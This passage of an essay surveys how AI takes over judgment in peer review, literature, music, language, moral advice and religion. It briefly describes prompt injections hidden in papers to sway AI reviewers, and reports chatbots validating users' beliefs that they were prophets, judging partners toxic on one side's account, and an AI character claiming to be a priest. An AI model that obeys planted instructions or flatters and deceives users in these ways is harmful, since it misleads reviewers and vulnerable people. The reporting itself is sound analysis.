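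Undisclosed use began earlier. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) compared word frequencies in reviews from before and after ChatGPT's release, and estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which suggests that reviewers used the models to save time rather than because they thought the models were better judges. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that the detection company Pangram had classed 21% of about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Detectors misclassify some texts, but errors would have to be very common to account for the roughly 16,000 reviews flagged.

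This use seems to affect which papers are accepted. Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The AI Review Lottery* that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of the reviews at ICLR 2024. When an AI-assisted review and a human one gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53.4% of cases. Among papers near the acceptance threshold, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. The researchers couldn't assign reviews at random, so these differences may exist only because more generous reviewers were more likely to use AI.

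Authors can exploit an AI reviewer in ways that wouldn't work on a person. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with hidden instructions to AI readers, such as a line in white text asking for a positive review. Anyone who submits a paper can try this, so submitters as well as whoever controls the AI can influence its verdict.

Conferences now have different rules on the use of language models. ICLR's rules for 2026 required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for everything they submitted. ICML, another large conference, offered two policies for 2026. One banned any use of language models in reviewing, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing but required reviewers to judge the paper themselves. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out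 that made a chatbot include telltale phrases in its review. They then rejected 497 papers by authors who had agreed to review without AI but used it anyway.

The method catches reviewers who paste a whole paper into a chatbot and copy the answer, but not a reviewer who asks a chatbot whether a paper is any good and puts the reply in her own words. The conference then records her review as a human judgment, even though the AI may have decided that the paper wasn't important enough.

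At conferences, AI has gained some of the power to decide which work matters, a power that mathematicians have so far largely kept in their own field. Acceptance at a leading conference helps a young researcher get a job, so a chatbot's opinion of a paper also affects who receives credit. AI has taken over less of the work of establishing the truth than it has in mathematics, since an AI reviewer can point out a suspicious result but somebody still has to repeat the experiment. Anyone who doubts a Lean proof can run the check again, but an author who suspects that a chatbot wrote an unfavourable review has no comparable way to test the verdict, because they don't know which model the reviewer used or what it was asked.

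## Literature, music and language: who sets taste

Readers, critics and prize juries have to decide whether a novel is good, because no proof assistant can check it. Bourdieu thought that their shared belief in a work's value partly creates that value. AI now produces a huge amount of music, pictures and prose, but people still mostly judge it by standards that human artists and institutions set. Everyday vocabulary is a partial exception, because people pick up words from chatbots without noticing.

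A novelist writes a book, a bookshop selects it for the front table, and a critic judges it. AI could take over making books and songs while people still select and judge them. Power over taste lies mainly in selecting and judging, so large numbers of AI songs don't by themselves give AI influence over which songs are considered good.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, describes how people could lose influence over all of this. Memetic capture is a process in which AI agents gradually displace the ways that communities produce, select, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't tell that this has happened. Sahoo names three mechanisms:

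- **Production.** AI makes stories, images and music more cheaply and tailors them to each person, so human artists lose audiences and income.
- **Selection.** Recommendation systems decide which works and ideas spread.
- **Participation.** AI companions, therapists and debating partners replace the people with whom we work out what we value.

Sahoo considers cultural loss more dangerous than economic loss because it is harder to see. People notice when they can't find work, but culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge whether it had got worse. This is a policy argument without new data. Evidence from other sources on cultural production and selection supports it only in part.

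### Blind comparisons of poems and prose

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that readers preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets. They had asked GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, for short poems in the style of ten poets, including Chaucer, Whitman and Plath, and kept the first five for each poet, regardless of quality. In one experiment, people who tried to tell the AI's poems from the real ones did slightly worse than chance. In another, 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality, and gave the AI's poems higher ratings.

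In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis went through the whole collection and found the AI poems easy to tell from the human ones. Almost all the AI poems had a regular metre and rhymed in four-line stanzas. A reader who guessed "AI" for every poem of that kind, and for every Shakespearean sonnet or lone couplet, would be right about 88% of the time. One of the "Chaucer" poems copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Davis agrees with Porter and Machery that people liked the AI's poems because they are easier to understand. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less.

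Casual readers disagreed with critics about poetry long before AI. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards published in 1929, in which students commented on poems without knowing who wrote them. They praised bombastic verse by Alfred Noyes and showed little enthusiasm for a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height. Critics kept their standing anyway, because it had never depended on casual readers agreeing with them.

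A test of AI writing that includes experts is therefore more informative. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, which train many literary novelists. These writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Judges chose either the better-written passage or, when shown the original author's text, the passage closer to that author's style.

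At first the models worked from the same instructions and sample excerpts as the human writers. The researchers then fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

| Share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
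| Better written, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

These percentages look less dramatic than the figures in the abstract, where Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios such as 8.16 for experts' judgments of style after fine-tuning. They divide the odds that readers chose the AI passage by the odds that they chose the human one. Since choosing one passage means rejecting the other, this squares the ordinary odds. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p,

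odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore corresponds to a probability of 74%, as the researchers' own model also predicts. The percentages for the prompted models follow from their odds ratios in the same way.

Experts and general readers disagreed most about the prompted models. Experts thought the AI passage was better written in about a quarter of comparisons, and general readers thought so in more than half. The experts also agreed with one another far more about quality, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while the general readers scored 0.08. The experts evidently shared a standard, which they may have learned in similar classrooms. The general readers had very different tastes, and their mild preference for AI is an average across them.

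Fine-tuning changed many of the experts' minds, largely because it removed clichés and other habits they disliked. This is bad for writers' incomes. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating a novel's length of text cost a median of $81, while the writers in the experiment would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning the raw text into a coherent book.

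The experiment is much weaker evidence that authority over taste has moved. Experts did some of the judging, and the models succeeded by learning from authors whom human juries had already honoured. The task also favoured the models, because a model trained on everything an author wrote has an advantage at imitating that author over a young novelist who has spent years developing her own voice. And the researchers tested only one passage from each fine-tuned model. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages. A small majority, 54%, preferred the AI's, but people who choose to take such a quiz may not be typical readers.

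### What an AI label costs

Readers usually like a work less once they know that AI made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports experiments on this with writing by ChatGPT. Across 16 experiments with 27,000 people, ratings fell by 6.2% on average when readers learned that AI was involved, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. The researchers tried humanising the AI and presenting the text as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites a similar experiment in which 565 participants rated the same paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when the label credited AI.

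A smaller experiment found that the byline had no reliable effect on ratings, but its sample was too small to rule out a drop of 6.2%. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories by Anthropic's model Claude. The stories averaged 4.72 out of 7 with a human byline and 4.52 with an AI byline, a drop of about 4%. They scored lowest with no byline, so the differences may be chance. The byline did change how much work readers imagined behind the story, typically 148 minutes for a human and 6 minutes for an AI. Readers who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more.

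Readers' disapproval of AI writing may not change what they do. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read the first half of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half were told that Brown had written it, and the rest were told that ChatGPT had. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations. But both groups spent about the same time reading, and when they could give up part of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending, their average offers differed by only 0.2 cents. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label did not significantly change what these people offered either.

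The participants were already halfway through, and by then they may have wanted to know what happened no matter who wrote it. The label could matter more to someone choosing a book in a shop. Even so, AI companies could apparently sell a lot of fiction to people who don't respect it.

Most works outside experiments carry no reliable label, so people guess whether a human or an AI made them. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people, mostly recruited through a popular blog, judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, and then named a favourite. AI had made 26 of the pictures. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to think that a human had made a picture if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between pictures and between people. The effect was positive for all 50 pictures. Among the people most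 hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, at least a third of people chose as their favourite an AI picture that they believed a human had made.

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may infer from their enjoyment that a person made it. The picture test can't show which, because people named their favourite after making all their guesses. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed Porter and Machery's data, in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author. With each extra point on the seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that the poet was human. So when people love something made by AI, many of them credit a human artist who doesn't exist, which does nothing for AI's reputation.

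Readers' distrust of AI-written text may also hurt human authors. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes research in which readers lost trust in AI-written text where they believed AI and human writing were mixed. Amazon has such a mix, so a reader there can suspect any book, including one written by a person.

### Deezer and the power to select

The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone had manipulated the play count, and Deezer pays no royalties for them. If the same rate still applied, genuine plays of AI tracks would be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

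Sahoo proposes an index for measuring how much influence humans keep over culture. It is a weighted average of four scores, with weights that add up to 1:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The production score is the share of widely consumed works made mainly by people, weighted by the attention each work gets. On Deezer it would be about 97–99%, even on days when most new tracks come from AI, because AI tracks have so far drawn only a small share of listening.

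Deezer's rules help keep AI's share low, so the figure doesn't only reflect what listeners think of AI music. The company removes AI tracks from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and by August 2026 it had done this to more than 42 million tracks. Spotify, by contrast, was not labelling AI music in August 2025. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) describes how a supposed band of four shaggy-haired men reached listeners through Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist.

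Deezer (2026) also examined the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined in October from other services. Nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track. In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Even a very small share of AI tracks could produce the 57% figure. If everyone had saved 500 songs and the AI tracks were scattered among them at random, one AI track in every 600 would be enough. Still, many people evidently listen to AI music without knowing it.

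The companies' choices matter more here than the software's. Deezer's algorithm picks songs for each listener, but people at Deezer decided to bar it from picking AI songs. Sahoo's selection score measures whether people or AI systems decide what to distribute, so it would miss who sets the rules for the AI. Deezer didn't need critics or musicians to approve its policy. It also has commercial reasons for the policy, since AI tracks could dilute the money it shares among artists, and it licenses its detection software to other companies. The upload and streaming figures depend on that software, which would count any AI track it missed as human.

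Deezer's rule also excludes AI songs and admits human ones regardless of quality. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*, reports that the company announced in July that it would also delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months. Unless Deezer limits these deletions to AI music, obscure human musicians could lose their songs too.

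Listeners mostly agree that the origin of music matters. In the Ipsos survey, 80% of people wanted clear labels on AI music, and 60% of streaming users wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the major charts. A place in the charts brings prestige, so the question of which tracks to allow is partly about who counts as a musician. Fewer streaming users (41%) would like to filter out AI music altogether, and 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

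### AI as a judge of style

AI would have more direct power over taste if people accepted its verdicts on books and songs. Researchers and companies already use language models to score creative writing (Haverals and Martin, 2025). In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin tested how these models respond to labels. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions for 30 of the styles. Then 556 people and 13 AI models compared Queneau's versions, in English translation, with GPT-4's and chose the one that better fitted the style.

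| Share of choices that went to GPT-4's version | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned a human prejudice against artificial creativity from their training text. The label for the human version also named Queneau, so some people may have responded to his fame.

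These models applied a human preference more strongly than people do, rather than a taste of their own, and changing a text's label could change their verdict on it. If a magazine screened submissions with such a model, a writer who admitted to using AI would probably lose out to one who hid it. Software that detects AI text would catch only some of the writers who hid it. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the detector Pangram recognised 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

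Whoever controls a model could also train it to favour a particular kind of writing. Human editors often disagree, but if many publishers relied on the same model, a manuscript that one of them rejected would probably be rejected by the others. The model could therefore have a large effect on literature even if no reader respected its opinion.

### Chatbots' words in human speech

Chatbots can influence how people speak even when nobody asks them for a judgment. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that ChatGPT tends to add when it edits human text, such as "delve", "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase". Because a chatbot may have written such words when they appear in an article, the researchers studied conversation. In a later version of the paper, they analysed 824,634 podcast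 episodes that a classifier judged unscripted. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected in science and technology podcasts.

Words also come into fashion by themselves, so the result depends on how one estimates each word's popularity without ChatGPT. For each word, the researchers constructed a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, chosen so that its popularity followed the same course as the word's before the release. The gap between the two after the release is their estimate of ChatGPT's influence.

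They then repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, each early enough that the following 18 months ended before ChatGPT existed. On average, the words that ChatGPT favours most showed no unusual acceleration after these dates. After the real date, 28 of the 36 most favoured words became more common relative to their controls. An unrelated fashion would have had to start at the same time and involve largely the same words.

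The change was uneven. Use of "delve" rose by only 9% in a sample of podcasts on all subjects and fell by 7% in sports podcasts. Speakers may also have learned the words indirectly, from colleagues or from articles written with ChatGPT's help.

To test whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Fashion can't explain this difference, because it would have affected both groups equally. Only 3% of participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

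People pick up words from one another to a similar extent, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots have any special authority. But chatbots do have unusual reach, because a popular model repeats the same words in conversations with hundreds of millions of people, whereas one person's favourite word spreads to friends and colleagues.

AI may also make people's writing more alike. Sahoo cites a 2023 study by Hohenstein and colleagues as evidence that AI already shapes the language people use with each other. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite research in which reliance on AI made stories less varied as a group. A good suggestion can help each writer while making everyone's work more similar. Researchers can rule out fashion as the cause by comparing people who write at the same time on the same task with and without AI suggestions. Davis's analysis of the poems suggests how narrow a model's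 range can be. Excluding the copied Chaucer, 42 of GPT-3.5's 49 imitations of ten very different poets were in four-line stanzas.

Sahoo's claim that people can't recognise cultural change as it happens fits some of these words better than others. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, when many people already knew it as a sign of AI writing. It then dropped to 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts. OpenAI's newer models used it less, but speakers also seem to have avoided it deliberately. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than expected, perhaps because fewer people associate them with chatbots.

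A podcaster who says "meticulous" isn't treating ChatGPT as an authority on good English, and probably doesn't know that it favors certain words. Chatbots would set the standard if teachers and editors began to correct people for not writing like chatbots. For now the risk is closer to the opposite, since Yakura and colleagues expect that listeners may come to think less of people who use words they associate with AI.

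## Moral and religious advice from chatbots

People ask chatbots whether a partner is treating them badly, whether they may break a promise, and what a passage of scripture means. They used to take such questions to friends, relatives, advice columnists or clergy. Accepting a chatbot's judgment on these questions is riskier than accepting its opinion of a poem, since it may lead someone to end her marriage. Few users rely entirely on chatbots for moral judgment, but in experiments people follow a chatbot's moral advice about as readily as a philosopher's. Clergy are less likely than columnists to lose authority to chatbots, because their standing depends only partly on giving good answers.

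### Moral verdicts in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest.

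The researchers wanted to know how often a chatbot leads people to judge by values that aren't their own. Because a transcript seldom reveals a person's own values, they measured the potential for this to happen. A conversation has what they call value-judgment distortion potential when the user delegates moral judgments to the AI, since the AI's values could then override the user's. They also rated authority projection, in which a user treats the AI's guidance as superior or final. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

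| Level | Value-judgment distortion potential | Share of conversations | Authority projection | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | User sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 | User treats the AI as an authority on particular subjects | 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | User regularly asks for moral verdicts, such as whether she is a good person | 1 in 210 | User regularly ranks the AI's judgment above her own | 1 in 8,500 |
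| Severe | User systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | User submits to the AI as a sovereign or divine authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases are rare, but at the rate for value judgments, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases among them.

Oddly, severe authority projection is more than twice as common as moderate. One reason may be that the severe category includes role-play. Some users called Claude "Master" as part of a game, and in many of the flagged conversations the user was the master and Claude the servant, the opposite of what the researchers were looking for. The severe rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many people sincerely submit to a chatbot.

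Moral questions cluster in a few subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for society and culture, 5% for health, and under 1% for software. These figures also cover false beliefs and actions at odds with a user's values, so the rates for value judgments alone must be lower.

Users mostly wanted Claude to judge someone they knew, or their own behaviour towards that person. Claude called partners manipulative or toxic and sometimes told users to leave them. Nearly all of these users had asked for a judgement, and few disputed it. But Claude had usually heard only one side. A friend who knows the couple may judge better, and a marriage counsellor can ask to see both partners.

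The rates are best treated as rough. The study covers only Anthropic's product, and users of other chatbots may behave differently. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and Anthropic's own model did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this test is easy to pass because the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones.

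The study also measured only the potential for harm. In the main sample, the researchers found no conversation in which a user's value judgments had demonstrably been distorted. But they could have detected such distortion only if the user regretted the judgment and said so in the same conversation, so finding no cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

The measure also rests on a contestable view of morality. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover their own values, so an AI that makes moral judgments for a user risks disempowering her even if it judges well. Many religious people would disagree. A Catholic who regularly asks a priest whether she has sinned, and believes what he tells her, would probably get at least a moderate rating if the priest were a chatbot. The researchers accept that deference isn't always harmful. Their rates are best read as estimates of how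 often people ask an AI to judge for them.

### A rising trend and favourable ratings

Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

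However, the people who rate conversations may have changed. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 50 for conversations of this kind and 400 complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, these conversations' share of ratings rises from 5% to 6.25%, even though nobody has become more deferential. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it.

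Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, but ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values or come to regret a judgment. So people tend to like a clear verdict when they receive it, though some later regret following it.

Developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to draw Claude into taking over a decision. Picking the answers that this model scored highest made little difference to how likely Claude was to take over. Ordinary training of this kind apparently doesn't teach a chatbot to hand a moral question back to the user, so a company that wanted this behavior would have to reward it specifically.

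### A chatbot against a newspaper ethicist

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a weekly *New York Times* column. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked 900 people recruited online to rate his advice and GPT-4o's. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that participants rated the AI's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". According to The Decoder, the comparison covered 50 dilemmas, and the ratings differed significantly on every quality except nuance.

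Earlier studies found similar results. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) found that 404 people shown questions from ten advice columns preferred ChatGPT's replies to the columnists'. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing which were by GPT-4 and which were by people. They rated GPT-4's higher, but undergraduates had written the human ones, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's advantage to its writing style.

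The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone who reads quickly may dislike an answer that Appiah thought about long and seriously. Casual readers' preferences are indeed weak evidence that the AI's advice is better, as they were for poems, but they are stronger evidence that such readers would accept it.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, dealt with some of these problems. They used 20 of Appiah's columns that were too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, and gave the model one of his replies to imitate so that style would matter less. They also recruited expert judges, including four pastors and a rabbi. When judges had to choose without knowing the source, they picked the AI's advice 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but the experts were too few to rule out chance.

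The researchers then tested whether knowing the source puts people off. They divided 642 people into three groups:

- People who saw only the dilemmas and chose between advice from a human expert and advice from an AI such as ChatGPT picked the AI in 27% of cases.
- People who read both pieces of advice, correctly labelled, preferred the AI's in 47% of cases.
- People who read both without labels preferred the AI's in 54% of cases.

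The rise from 27% to 47% may mean that much of people's distrust disappears once they read the advice, but it may also reflect a change in the question. The first group said whom they would rather ask, and the others said which advice was more useful. Someone can find a chatbot's answer useful and still want to talk to a person. The drop from 54% to 47% is a clearer measure of the AI label's effect, about 7 percentage points, because only the labels differed.

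### Advice without reasons

People can prefer a piece of advice without changing their minds because of it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) measured changes in people's views on everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online.

In the first of three studies, 189 people in Britain read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but advice attributed to the philosopher did not influence them significantly more. On a 100-point scale, selfish and generous advice left people's answers 13 points apart under one label and 15 under the other, a difference well within chance.

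The second study tested whether a bad record weakens a chatbot's influence. Participants first asked "AdviceAI" for help with other problems. It gave some participants sensible answers and others absurd ones, such as recommending interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. People rated the absurd version far lower. Then everyone received the same advice about a dilemma they had already judged. The advice shifted their judgments at least as much when it came from the absurd version.

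In the third study, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people. It gave some of them plausible reasons, some only a neutral summary of the dilemma, and the rest nonsense about sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels. The recommendation moved people about 10 points towards selfishness when it came with plausible reasons and about 7 points when it came with only the summary, a difference that was not significant. When it came with nonsense, people moved about 7 points towards generosity.

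Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether moral advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. This conclusion may be slightly too strong. Anyone can see why a man might prefer $300 to $200, so explaining the reasons told participants little they didn't know. Reasons might matter more in a harder case, as they seemed to on Jones and colleagues' factual questions.

If people will follow moral advice without being given reasons, a model's leanings can influence them without persuading them. Those leanings differ from ordinary people's and change between versions. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that on two famous dilemmas, ChatGPT's advice became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to total consequences and less to individual rights. The researchers could not tell whether this came from the training text, users'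 own leanings or the developers' ethical views. PsyPost describes a study in which four older models endorsed doing nothing in moral dilemmas more often than 285 Americans did. Few users know that their chatbot has a moral leaning, let alone that an update has changed it, whereas a columnist's regular readers can come to know her views.

### Believers who consult chatbots

Faith leaders ranked below chatbots in the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys of trust, but those surveys did not cover religious questions. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) does. The American company, which studies religion, surveyed 1,514 adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later. Among practising Christians, 34% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, and 60% disagreed. Among all adults, 30% agreed, compared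 with 39% of Generation Z and 44% of millennials, so older adults must be much more sceptical.

| | Practising Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually | 48% | 12% |
| Worry that AI will misinterpret scripture | 83% | 94% |
| Worry that AI will act as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |
| Worry that AI will replace pastors or other spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |

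Some people must be both trusting and worried, since 48% and 83% add up to more than 100%. Pastors are less worried than practising Christians that chatbots will replace pastors. Pastors may know better how much of their work a chatbot can't do, or they may underestimate how often their congregations use one.

In the same surveys, about a third of practising Christians had asked AI about the Bible or for spiritual guidance in the past month, though Barna found that such questions ranked near the bottom of their uses for it. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* points out that Barna's partner in this research, Gloo, is partly an AI company that sells its services to churches. The article also suggests that a chatbot may select theological arguments that suit a user's existing views, whereas a human adviser might challenge those views.

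Sharma and colleagues found a few users who kept returning to Claude for interpretations of dreams, visions and divine signs. Many of them dismissed human guides, for example by claiming to have risen above their teachers, although some still prayed alone or occasionally went to church. For these people, human guides have clearly lost authority. In other conversations, Claude told users who believed they were prophets that they were right, whereas a priest or rabbi would probably have doubted them and might have suggested seeing a doctor.

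AI also reaches believers through their clergy. Christianity Daily reports that more than 41% of the pastors in Barna's survey use it for Bible study or to prepare sermons. *Americans split on pastors using AI* (Foley, 2026) reports that the public is divided over the practice. Congregations credit the pastor for a sermon prepared with AI, much as patients credit a doctor who consults AI without telling them.

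### What a religious office rests on

*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of a Buddhist temple that had introduced a robot preacher and a randomised experiment in a Taoist temple. In both places, people found the robot less credible than a human preacher, and those who heard it showed less religious commitment. A further online experiment suggested that a preacher needs to seem to have a mind to be credible. Listeners want to know that a preacher believes the sermon and tries to live by it, which good wording can't prove.

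Some religious offices also carry powers that don't depend on giving good advice. A Catholic who goes to confession receives both counsel and absolution. A chatbot may give wiser counsel than the priest, but the Church teaches that only an ordained priest can absolve, and that his absolution is valid even if he is a fool or a sinner. When the American group Catholic Answers launched an AI character called Father Justin in April 2024, users reported that it claimed to be a real priest and offered them absolution. Within days, the group had removed the character's title and clerical dress. In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican says that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person and warns against turning to it as a substitute for God.

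Community ties protect the authority of other clergy. Many Protestant congregations choose their own pastor, who conducts their weddings, visits them in hospital and buries their parents. Religious authority can also rest on revelation. Believers who hold that God gave a commandment obey it for that reason, not because somebody argued for it well, so a chatbot with better arguments has no obvious claim to overrule it. A chatbot can still quote scripture, but then the dispute is over who may interpret the text.

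Chatbots most threaten the authority of clergy when it depends on interpreting scripture or religious law. A mufti, a Muslim scholar who answers questions about religious law, owes his authority largely to his learning. So does a pastor whose main task is to explain the Bible, especially in churches that teach that every believer can read it without a priest. A chatbot can answer the same questions at any hour, and whoever controls it decides how it handles questions that divide denominations, such as divorce. Even so, most American pastors don't want AI to avoid difficult theological questions, Mbah reports in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds*.

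If members come to church for weddings and funerals but ask a chatbot how to treat their spouses, the church could therefore keep its rites but lose much of its influence over daily conduct. Church leaders still have some chance to influence this, since one in three practising Christians want their pastor's guidance on AI. But only 12% of pastors feel ready to give it, and Mbah reports in *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds* that many churches have no rules even for their own use of AI.

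## When deferring to an AI over an expert is justified

Following a chatbot isn't always a mistake, though many people in these experiments did so for poor reasons. An AI system may be right more often than the expert it contradicts. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can be an authority and how far people should let its judgment replace their own. In practice, a person who needs an authority usually knows too little to tell whether the AI or the expert is better.

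### Can an AI be an epistemic authority?

On the standard view, an authority on a subject knows or understands much more about it than a novice. Knowledge requires belief, and on most accounts language models have no beliefs. If so, they can't be authorities, however good their answers are.

The philosopher Rico Hauswald proposes a different definition in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). He argues that users relate to chatbots in much the same way as novices relate to experts. As Mizrahi (2025) explains in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Hauswald sees three ways to respond: deny that chatbots are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or revise the concept of authority. He chooses the last. On his account, a user defers to a chatbot when she takes its output as a strong enough sign of the truth to believe what it suggests. The output must be reliably connected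 to the truth, but the chatbot doesn't need to believe anything. Lange agrees that an authority doesn't need beliefs. He finds it very plausible that some AI systems already serve as authorities, and he counts this against any theory that requires beliefs.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad. Tree rings, for example, would be an authority on a tree's age because they reliably indicate it. Hauswald could accept this, as Zagzebski accepts thermometers. He could also add Jäger's requirement that an authority be able and prepared to help people reach their goals. A chatbot, unlike a tree, can answer follow-up questions, but "prepared" may bring back the requirement of a mind. Bell thinks the definition matters little, because calling both a doctor and a chatbot authorities doesn't help a patient choose between them. He would treat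 the AI as if it were a human source and check each time whether some known difference undermines the comparison.

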